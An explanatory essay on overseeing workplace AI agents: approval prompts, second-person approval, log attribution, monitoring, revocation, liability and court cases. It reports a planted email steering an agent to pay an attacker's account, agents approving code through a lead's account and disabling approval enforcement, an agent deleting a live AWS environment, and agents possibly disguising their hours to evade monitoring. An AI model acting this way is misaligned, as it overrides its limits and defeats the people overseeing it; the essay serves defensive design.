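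People seem to engage more with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or doesn't address the task, and Anthropic's figures don't separate those reasons from safety concerns. So although the 39% is good evidence that people read plans, it only indirectly suggests that they would spot a dangerous step.

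Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. One group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Overall, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. The approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because the rule-writers saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", but writing rules clearly didn't make them stricter.

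So the subject of the remaining decisions probably matters more. Instead of forty separate prompts, Alice could get one payment list each afternoon with the exceptions at the top, such as two invoices above their purchase orders and one supplier with a new bank account. Fixed rules could handle the routine payments, and she could spend ten minutes on those three exceptions.

With this arrangement, one careless click would release every payment on the list. The approval must apply only to the exact payees, accounts and amounts listed, and the payment system should reject any later changes. A plan that Alice approves in the morning can't cover what the agent finds in the afternoon's mail, so the agent will still have to interrupt her sometimes.

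### Approval by a second person

The employee is a convenient approver because they know the work, but they also gave the agent its task and want it finished. An attacker who takes over the employee's computer may also be able to approve requests in the employee's name. Having a second person approve requests can avoid both problems.

*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person controls all of it. *Commercial Security* describes Clark and Wilson's argument that most commercial systems need accurate records more than secrecy, and that separating functions is an important way to protect those records. NIST's version of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, is meant to make abuse difficult without collusion. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a stricter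 form, dual authorisation, in which two authorised people must approve an action. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

Second reviewers can also fall into habits. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which the study couldn't measure, but that wouldn't obviously explain why approval of human-written code fell.

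The control weakens further when both people rely on agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft guidance that gives a finance example in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. It also quotes the objection that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

Two agents can make the same mistake even if neither is trying to get round the rule. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that two-person approval works because the reviewers bring different knowledge and make largely unrelated errors. Agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool both. Suppose each agent misses 10% of bad payments. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad payments get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 10% do, the same share as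 with one agent.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports measurements from a small financial-technology company, where a team of three engineers required someone other than the author to approve each code change. From 3 October, all 263 changes to the main version of the product met this rule, excluding those from automated update software. But for 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the technical lead's account. An agent had also worked on at least 57 of those 71 changes.

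Manji, the technical lead, doesn't know which of the 71 approvals reflected a personal decision. Some did, but nobody could use any of the 71 to prove that a second person had agreed. In an earlier period, agents working through the same account had also switched off enforcement of the approval rule around individual changes.

Even when a person makes the decision, such a system can drop the conditions attached to it. One engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a misleading figure first. The platform counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix.

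Manji recommends giving agents their own identities and counting only approvals from identities that no agent can use. That would show that a person approved a request, but not that they looked at it. For financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether reviewers take time over requests and whether they sometimes edit or reject them. It also suggests planting incorrect but harmless requests, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve requests reflexively, the paper would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings imply. That seems right to me, and a company could start by planting a few fake invoices a month.

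### One payment by Alice's agent

Suppose Alice asks her agent to compare a printing supplier's invoices with the ledger. The agent finds a $4,400 invoice for a $4,000 purchase order. It also finds an email, written by an attacker, that explains the price rise and gives a new bank account. The agent decides to settle the invoice and prompts Alice: "Pay $4,400 to your printing supplier?"

The prompt is the employee's fifty-first of the day. She recognises the supplier and the amount is well under her $10,000 limit, so she clicks "allow". She has no chance of stopping the fraud, because the prompt doesn't mention the new account. Her click also authorises a payment when the task was only a comparison. She is allowed to release payments of this size, but accepting a price above the purchase order may be up to the manager who placed the order. The company can later show that she approved paying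 the supplier $4,400, but not that she agreed to send it to that account.

A better approval prompt would tell Alice that she had asked only for a comparison, that the payment is $400 above the order, and that the account number came from an email received on Tuesday. The payment system should supply the last two facts by comparing the request with the purchase order and verified account in its own records. Alice would then have a good reason to phone the supplier on the number already on file.

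Now suppose the company also requires a second approval. It chooses Carla, a treasury supervisor, rather than Ben, because Ben can change suppliers' bank details and would then control both the account and the payment. If Carla asks her own agent whether the payment looks right, that agent may read the same email and report that the supplier has explained the increase. If she approves on that basis, two people will have approved a payment that no one has checked. Her approval adds a check only if she looks at the order and the verified account herself, or asks Alice whether anyone has phoned the supplier.

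The nightly import can't pay anyone, so it never needs an approval like this. A separate service account for paying approved invoices would send the $4,400 to the attacker as soon as it found both approvals, unless its rules also required a check of the bank account.

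## Recording whether the employee or the agent acted

After a wrong payment or an unexplained ledger change, the company will want to know who made it. *Attribution* means establishing from evidence which person or agent took an action, and under whose authority. How much of this a log can show depends largely on how the agent got its access.

### One ledger change in three logs

Suppose Alice asks her agent to compare a supplier's invoices with the ledger. The agent finds that someone entered a $2,100 invoice as $1,920, and it changes the entry, which she hadn't asked for. The ledger might record the change in any of these ways (the format is invented):

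```
Alice's session
2026-12-02 14:32:07  user=alice  device=LAPTOP-114
  update INV-2207  amount 1920.00 -> 2100.00

Delegated token
2026-12-02 14:32:07  user=alice  actor=invoice-agent
  update INV-2207  amount 1920.00 -> 2100.00

Shared service account
2026-12-02 14:32:07  user=svc-finance-assistant  host=app-03
  update INV-2207  amount 1920.00 -> 2100.00
```

| Access used | What an investigator can conclude | What remains open |
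|---|---|---|
| Alice's session | The change came from her session on her laptop | Whether Alice, her agent or an intruder made it |
| Delegated token | The invoice agent made it, with access derived from hers | Whether she asked for it |
| Shared service account | The finance assistant made it | Which of its 200 users it was working for |

The `actor` field appears only if the ledger copies the agent's identity from the token into its log. For the shared account, an investigator can check the assistant's own records, but if three employees had requests running at 14:32, the assistant may have been acting for any of them.

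The nightly import is much easier to investigate. Its account can only add rows, so it couldn't have made this change. If it adds a bad row, a developer can read the code, feed it the same email and get the same row. Rerunning the agent might not reproduce the change, because an agent can take different steps each time it gets the same request.

### Which task the change belonged to

Suppose that at 14:10 Alice had also told the agent to correct any of last month's entries that didn't match their invoices. The agent did what she asked if the 14:32 change was part of that task, but overreached if it was part of the comparison, and the delegated entry is the same in both cases.

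*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that this problem affects any log in which no field depends on the delegation behind each event. If the agent had two delegations at the time, there are at least two ways to divide the events between them that would produce the same log. Tracing tools record which call triggered which, but they don't solve this because one delegation can cover several unconnected chains of calls.

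Two researchers propose a gateway that attaches a delegation identifier to each tool call when the call is made. A session number wouldn't be enough, because a retry can start a new session and a sub-agent has sessions of its own. The system also has to record which delegation led to which, and to distinguish an action that had no delegation from one whose record is missing. Both researchers work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, but their proof doesn't depend on any product.

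The link to Alice can also disappear when agents hand work to each other. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the log records one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that started the task. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, would have the coordinating agent's log include the full record from each agent it used. A summary such as "the agent decided X" leaves out who asked for the action and on what authority.

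### Why impersonation destroys non-repudiation

Non-repudiation requires evidence that only one party could have produced, such as a signature made with a key that only Alice controls. A log entry from her session doesn't qualify, because the agent can produce an identical one.

In terms of probability, an investigator starts with some odds that Alice rather than the agent made the change, and multiplies them by

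P(entry | Alice made the change) / P(entry | the agent made the change).

When the employee and the agent produce identical log entries, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the log doesn't change the odds of which one acted. If the agent makes 95% of the changes in Alice's account, the odds are 19 to 1 that it made any particular change. An investigator would get the same odds for a change Alice made herself to hide a fraud.

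Delegation helps because an entry with an `actor` field points to the agent. An entry without the field points to Alice only if the agent had no access to her session. If a company gives the agent its own token but lets it keep control of her browser, the agent could still act through her session.

*SARC* also calls for non-repudiation that prevents anyone from attributing an action to a person who didn't authorise the chain of steps behind it.

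### Blaming Alice, or blaming the agent

Suppose the supplier's $2,100 invoice was a duplicate, and the company overpaid. An auditor finds Alice's name on the entry and concludes that she was careless or dishonest. She replies that she asked the agent only for a comparison. If the company kept no record of her request, she can't prove this, and others may reasonably suspect that she is making an excuse.

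The opposite error is to believe that excuse when it's false. Alice could raise the amount herself for a friend's company and say the agent must have done it. Or she could tell the agent to raise it, then claim it misunderstood her. She could also send planted text from a private email address to her work account and ask the agent an innocent question about that supplier. Her employer's records would then look much like those of an outside attack.

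The ledger entry alone can't separate these explanations. A fuller set of records often can:

| Record | The agent overreached | An email steered the agent | Alice changed the entry herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A comparison | A comparison | No request that explains the change |
| Content the agent read | Ordinary invoices | Text calling for the change | Nothing relevant |
| Approval | None, or one for something else | None, or one based on a misleading prompt | None |
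| Tool call | A ledger update at 14:32:07 | A ledger update at 14:32:07 | No matching call |
| Effect | Amount changed | Amount changed | Amount changed |

If Alice told the agent to make the change, the records should include her instruction. If she planted the email, the records will match the middle explanation, and investigators will have to find out who sent the email and who gained from the payment.

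The tool call record is the best evidence of whether the agent acted, provided it is complete and unaltered. An agent on Alice's laptop may keep its log in a file that she or the agent can edit, so the harness should send each record straight to a system where neither can change it. Storing the harness's request number in the ledger also helps, because matching ledger entries to tool calls by time becomes unreliable when the agent makes several changes a second.

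OpenAI recommends combining information from three sources. An access gateway can record what the agent attempted, software on the device can record the machine's state, and the harness can supply the purpose and the credentials used. Investigators also need the result of each call so they can tell a blocked attempt from a completed change.

Long records are hard to search by hand. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) proposes a system that takes an action, the agent's history and a question in ordinary language, such as where a particular value came from. It returns the relevant passages and the steps connecting them to the action. An investigator could use it to quickly find the invoice that contained the $2,100 figure. The result is an inference about what influenced the model, so a company shouldn't discipline Alice based on it alone.

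### The privacy cost of keeping the evidence

The instruction the agent received and the content it read are the most useful records for judging why it acted, but also the most intrusive to keep. If the agent reads 200 documents a day and the company stores a copy of each, the archive will hold 50,000 copies after 250 working days. Some will contain salaries, legal advice or customers' details. The security staff who run the archive may not have been allowed to open the originals, and anyone who breaks into it gets all the copies at once.

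The prompts also reveal a lot about Alice. She might ask the agent to move a meeting because of a medical appointment, or to help her word a complaint about her manager. If she thinks her manager can read those requests, she may take them to a personal AI account instead.

OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions while minimising stored content. Mishra and Sharad's design goes further and doesn't inspect prompts or documents. It reduces each action to a basic verb (read, write, share or invoke) and can add labels such as "confidential" or "external". These records would show that the agent read a confidential file and then shared something outside the company, but not whether it was following instructions in an email. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that their system doesn't infer intent.

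A company could keep the basic records for years and the content for a few months, and require two people to agree before anyone opens the content. It could also store a reference to each document with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the document does. But the hash won't help an investigator if Alice has since deleted the email. Overpayments can take months to surface, so a company that keeps content only briefly will sometimes delete the evidence that would have cleared her.

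### Monitoring built around human habits

Many companies use monitoring software that learns each account's normal activity and raises an alert when something unusual happens. If Alice usually opens about 40 files a day, between nine and six, the software might raise an alert when her agent opens 600 in her session.

At first this sets off an alert every day. The security team will probably mute it, or the software will come to treat 600 files a day as normal for Alice. If she later copies 300 files to take to a competitor, she'll be well within her usual range. If she and the agent had separate identities, the software could learn a pattern for each.

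Some behaviour does show that an agent acted. Practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cited an agent that was active on a code repository for 56 hours without a break. One of them warned that people could instruct future agents to keep business hours and simulate lunch breaks. Alice's agent works mostly when she does, so even without such instructions its hours would not distinguish it from her.

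Software on the laptop can look for agents more directly, but it can't reliably identify them by behaviour either. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that many ordinary developer tools, like agents, keep a connection to a remote service open and run commands. They tested 12 synthetic agents on one Windows workstation, along with "behavioural twins", the same programs connected to a non-AI service. Two detection rules based on behaviour flagged every twin.

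Their own detector also checks which service a program is talking to. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs, though it caught an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three. The test was small. An investigator could use the detector to establish that Alice had an agent running that afternoon, but not that the agent made the change at 14:32.

### Tracing an agent from outside the company

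Outsiders have even less evidence of who acted. In 2026, an agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but couldn't tell from the traffic whose agent it was. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to link such an agent to the account that pays for its model. It relies on the model's vendor logging what each account sends. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal called a *canary* in something the agent will read. It notes the time and asks the vendor to search its logs from around then for the canary. The vendor then looks up the account behind any match.

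If the operator isn't trying to hide, the canary can be a made-up reference code in a support message. The search found every code the researchers put into a conversation, but some codes on web pages disappeared when software extracted or summarised the text before the model saw it.

A malicious operator can strip out such codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tested canaries based on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. The authority secretly picks several of these properties, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain enough of them. With five properties planted, the results were:

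| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The error rate in the last column matters at a large vendor. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the search window, a 1.5% error rate would produce 150 false matches. A stricter setting with nine planted properties cut the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The vendor would still need to investigate a match before suspending anyone.

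The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent ran on a small open model, and the researchers searched their own test data rather than a vendor's live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method needs the vendor's cooperation, and it can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own machines.

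Even a perfect match identifies only an account, and a company may use one account for hundreds of employees. If Alice's agent misused a supplier's website, the supplier could use this method to trace the misuse to her company. The company would still need its own records to find out what she had asked the agent to do.

### How many companies can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software for containing attacks inside a network. If Illumio ran the survey, it had an interest in a low figure.

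A survey by Salt Security, which sells security for agents, found a much lower figure, with only 12.5% of organisations fully tracking their agents' actions, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). In February, Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, had asked 300 enterprise leaders about something harder, whether they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Stojan's *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026) reports that 26% were very confident they could.

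The wording of the question clearly has a large effect on the answers. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) gives the full results of the Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 31% of organisations let agents use human identities. Only 32% of the 228 respondents said they could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, yet 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

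All these figures are respondents' opinions of their own companies. A company could learn more by picking ten of last month's ledger changes and asking someone to find the instruction that led to each one.

### Stopping the task and revoking the authority

An investigation often starts while the agent is still working. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of security in systems with several agents, treats attributing actions and quickly revoking access as separate goals. A company may know exactly which agent is making changes and still be unable to stop it quickly.

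Stopping the task and revoking its authority are separate steps, and tokens already issued can outlast both.

| What the company does | What ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the task in the harness | The agent's next steps | Calls already sent, scheduled jobs and work handed to other agents |
| Revokes Alice's grant to the agent | New tokens under that grant | The running task, for as long as its existing tokens work |
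| Shuts down the agent's machine | Everything running on it | Work on other machines, and valid tokens held there |

Suppose Alice's agent passes an approved payment to the treasury team's payments agent at 9:58, and the payments agent obtains a token that lasts until 10:30. The security team stops Alice's agent at 10:00 and revokes her grant at 10:01. The payments agent still releases the money at 10:12, because its token is valid and nobody has told the payment system about the revocation. To prevent this, the team would have to revoke that token as well, or the payment system would have to check at 10:12 whether Alice's grant was still active.

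OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected and then verify that downstream work has stopped. It also recommends practising this before giving agents broad autonomy. In Baron's survey, 49% of organisations said they would revoke an agent's session tokens and 42% said they would shut down its computing environment, while 7% had no clear way to revoke access. Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke access quickly. Shutting down the environment can also erase records stored only there, so the company should copy them elsewhere as the agent works.

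### When Alice leaves or changes jobs

If Alice leaves, disabling her account should stop the authorisation server from issuing new tokens in her name. Her agent's current task may then fail partway, perhaps after correcting 30 of 50 ledger entries. Somebody has to finish or reverse the task, and can use the record of tool calls to see where it stopped. If the agent has its own account, it may keep running on a schedule that nobody now owns. The nightly import also keeps running, but a named team still looks after it.

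A change of role is easier to miss because Alice's account stays active. Suppose she moves to payroll and forgets that every Friday the agent searches her files for news of a supplier and emails the supplier an update. The agent's permissions are still *A* ∩ *G* ∩ *T*, but *A* now includes payroll files. If *G* covers the shared drive and *T* is just "Alice's files", the Friday search will include people's salaries. She also no longer has authority to write to suppliers for the accounts team.

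The safest approach is to end all her agent's tasks and grants on the day she moves and have her successor restart the useful ones under their own name. This requires a list of those tasks and grants. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of enterprises have AI agents in their systems that they didn't know about, and an unlisted agent will probably be missed.

The company also has to decide how long to keep Alice's mailbox after she leaves. If it deletes the mailbox after 30 days, it may also delete the only copies of the emails her agent read. If a supplier disputed a payment three months later, the company would then have a ledger entry in her name but no way to check what led to it.

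## Who answers for what the agent does

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down in one of the company's regions in mainland China. An engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon and its critics seem to agree on these facts, but not on who was at fault. *Accountability* is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for an action and bear its consequences, and good records of who acted don't settle who has that duty.

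### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

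Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. Someone had misconfigured a role (a named set of permissions), which Amazon said could happen with any developer tool or manual action. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said Kiro asks for authorisation by default. But Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

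| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated the environment | Not confirmed or denied |
| Permissions | The agent had the engineer's | The engineer's were "broader than expected" |
| Second approval | Not required | Made mandatory for production access afterwards |
| Effect | 13 hours without a customer-facing system | "Extremely limited", with no customer inquiries |
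| A second outage | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and at least one was critical of how AWS used the tools. Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather blame a role than the agent.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. The role's broad permissions made the deletion possible, but someone or something still had to choose it. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command. But an engineer trying to fix a fault would probably hesitate before deleting a live system, if only because they would have to explain the decision afterwards.

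"User error" is also an odd name for a misconfigured role, because the person who uses a role often isn't the one who set it up. Each account points to different people:

| | If the agent's choice was the main cause | If the role was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Let an agent change a live system without watching it closely | Used access that was too wide, and may not have known |
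| The role's owner | Let the agent inherit everything the engineer could do | Configured the role wrongly or failed to review it |
| The Kiro team | Built an agent that chose a destructive repair | Has little to answer for, if Kiro asked before acting |
| Management | Let engineers use agents without the usual second approval | Had no process that caught the mistake |

Management bears some responsibility in both columns. The Decoder finds Amazon's claim of user error hard to reconcile with the safeguards the company added afterwards. A company can improve a process without admitting that the old one caused an accident, but only managers could have made peer review mandatory, and they did so after the outage. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production without peer review,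 "AI or not".

Amazon hasn't explained what happened to Kiro's authorisation prompt. Either someone had turned it off or someone approved the change. Approval would be only weak evidence that the engineer was careless, because people often approve dangerous commands.

### Knowledge, control and benefit

Theories of responsibility are usually based on what a person knew and could control. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the stricter one, a person is responsible if they made a free choice and actually knew the relevant facts. In the other, which is closer to negligence, the person must have caused the damage and is expected to understand and avoid its reasonably foreseeable consequences.

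The AWS engineer would probably count as innocent under the strict version, since nothing suggests they knew the agent would take down a service. Their innocence is much less clear under the negligence version. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, the managers who had decided how engineers could use the tool could have foreseen them at least as easily as the engineer could.

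Benefit is a third test. A company that keeps the gains from a risky practice while someone else pays for the accidents has little reason to make the practice safer. For Alice's agent, the three tests give different answers:

| | Knowledge | Control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | What she asked for and what the supplier normally charges | Her instructions and whether to stop the task | Less tedious work |
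| Her manager, or the owner of the ledger or payment system | Which actions could do serious damage | Permissions, payment limits and approval rules | A faster department |
| Her employer | How often agents go wrong across the company, if it collects reports | Whether to use agents, for which work, and how much to spend on controls | Most of the saved labour |
| The vendor | How the model fails across many customers | The model, the harness and the default settings | Revenue |

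Nobody in the table has all the knowledge or all the control, but the blame doesn't have to be divided among the four of them. In the same incident, the owner of the payment system can be fully answerable for letting an agent pay unverified accounts, and Alice can be fully answerable for ignoring a warning.

Responsibility is usually easier to assign for a service account. The team that runs a nightly import, for example, wrote its code, knows what it is for and can change its permissions. If the import adds a false row, the team has to explain why. This works only if someone has recorded who owns the account, and many companies haven't. Responsibility is also harder to assign when 200 people share a service account through an assistant, because the account's owner doesn't know what any of them will ask for.

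A RACI chart, which Mo and colleagues use as the basis for their role-based models, is a common way to assign responsibility in advance. For each activity, it lists who is responsible for doing the work, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. Because responsibility and accountability are separate, a chart could make Alice responsible for reviewing invoice comparisons and the head of finance accountable for letting agents access the payment system. The chart won't help if the head of finance has no power to change the agent's permissions.

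### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a common mistake in assigning responsibility. When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even though they may have had very little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

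Alice could easily become one, because her name is on the ledger entry and she clicked "allow". The people who chose the model, connected it to the payment system and wrote the prompt don't appear in the payment record. The AWS engineer was in a similar position after Amazon attributed the outage to user error.

The opposing view is that a person who delegates work should have a duty to supervise it. Alice chose to use the agent for this task, and she alone knows exactly what she meant by her request. If she had no responsibility for the result, she could approve everything without checking it. Managers can't avoid blame for a trainee's work by saying that the trainee did it, and it would be strange if they could avoid blame by saying that software did it.

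This is right about the parts of the work that Alice can supervise. She can give a clear instruction, refuse to use the agent for things she isn't allowed to do herself, read a short list of exceptions and stop the agent when something looks wrong. She can't keep up with the agent, or notice a new bank account that the approval prompt doesn't mention. The analogy with a trainee also fails here, since a manager can usually question a trainee, watch how they work and give them less to do until they improve.

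Alice's duty to supervise the agent should depend on what her employer has made possible. If the company wants to rely on her review, it has to give her the facts and enough time to consider them, and accept that she'll sometimes refuse. A company that sends her sixty prompts a day and then cites her approval as proof of supervision is making her take the blame for failures she had little chance to prevent.

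### Authority and the employer's liability

Courts start from older rules about people who act for others. The details vary by country, but the main ideas are similar in the common-law systems of the United States, Canada and Britain.

A person has *actual authority* when the company has told them they may do something, or when their job clearly implies it. Alice has actual authority to pay ordinary invoices of up to $10,000. *Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider sees. If the company's own conduct leads a supplier to reasonably believe that Alice may agree to a price, her agreement can bind the company even if an internal rule forbade her to make it.

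Suppose Alice's agent emails the printing supplier from her address and accepts a price of $4,400 instead of $4,000. She never asked for this, and company policy leaves such decisions to the manager who placed the order. But the company made Alice the supplier's usual contact, and the supplier can't see her instructions, the policy or the limits in the agent's token. The supplier can reasonably argue that the company accepted the new price.

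The argument would be weaker if the email came from an account labelled as an AI assistant and the company had told suppliers that the assistant couldn't agree to prices. A label alone may not be enough. But if the company then honours ten orders the assistant placed, a supplier could reasonably expect it to honour the eleventh.

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. A company counts as a person for this purpose, but a program can't agree to anything, own money or pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, nevertheless uses the term "electronic agent". It lets such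 software form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, but the contract binds the people or companies that use the software.

An employer is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called *vicarious liability*. If Alice carelessly sends a supplier's price list to its competitor, the supplier can generally claim against her company.

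That rule doesn't fit delegated agents neatly, because it normally needs a wrong by an employee. Suppose Alice gave a sensible instruction and the agent still leaked the price list. Alice wasn't careless, and what the software did isn't a wrong in law, so the supplier would have to rely on something else, such as the company's own carelessness in giving the agent unrestricted email, or a confidentiality clause in the contract between the supplier and the company. The clause may be easier to rely on, since a breach of contract usually doesn't require carelessness.

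### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a small Canadian case, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the discount after their trip. Moffatt bought tickets, the airline refused the refund, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

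Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

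Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* lists what this required: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, it negligently gave false or misleading information, and Moffatt relied on that information and suffered a loss as a result. A company that had taken reasonable care over its chatbot's answers might therefore have a defence, but blaming the chatbot would not be one.

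The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that the parties apparently gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who designed it. The chatbot also only supplied information, whereas an agent that changes a booking or moves money would raise further questions about authority and consent. Still, a court seems unlikely to be more sympathetic to Air Canada's argument if Alice's agent had sent the misleading message from her own email account.

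### Amazon v. Perplexity

An employee's agent may also work on systems that belong to someone else. Alice can let it use her login to a supplier's portal, but the supplier may object. A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has become the main US test of whether a user's permission is enough when the system's owner objects.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

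In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the Comet assistant from Amazon's site. According to Courthouse News, the judge found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On that view, the user's permission isn't enough once the system's owner objects.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order on 4 August, but it didn't hold that the user's permission does suffice. It decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, because of how the assistant works:

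1. The user tells the assistant what to do on Amazon's site.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's own computer sends the requests to Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, the court treated the user as the one who had access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent.

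The decision is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website. An office agent that runs in its vendor's cloud could easily meet the second condition. The court also left open claims based on contract or tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), and it was reviewing a temporary order rather than deciding the whole case.

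On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September in which Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. It told Muse's users that access by an unauthorised agent breaks Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

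That message is aimed at the user, who also bears much of the remaining legal risk. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also have broken its terms. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Breaking such terms can be expensive. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that won an appeal over collecting public data from LinkedIn, later accepted a $500,000 judgment after the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

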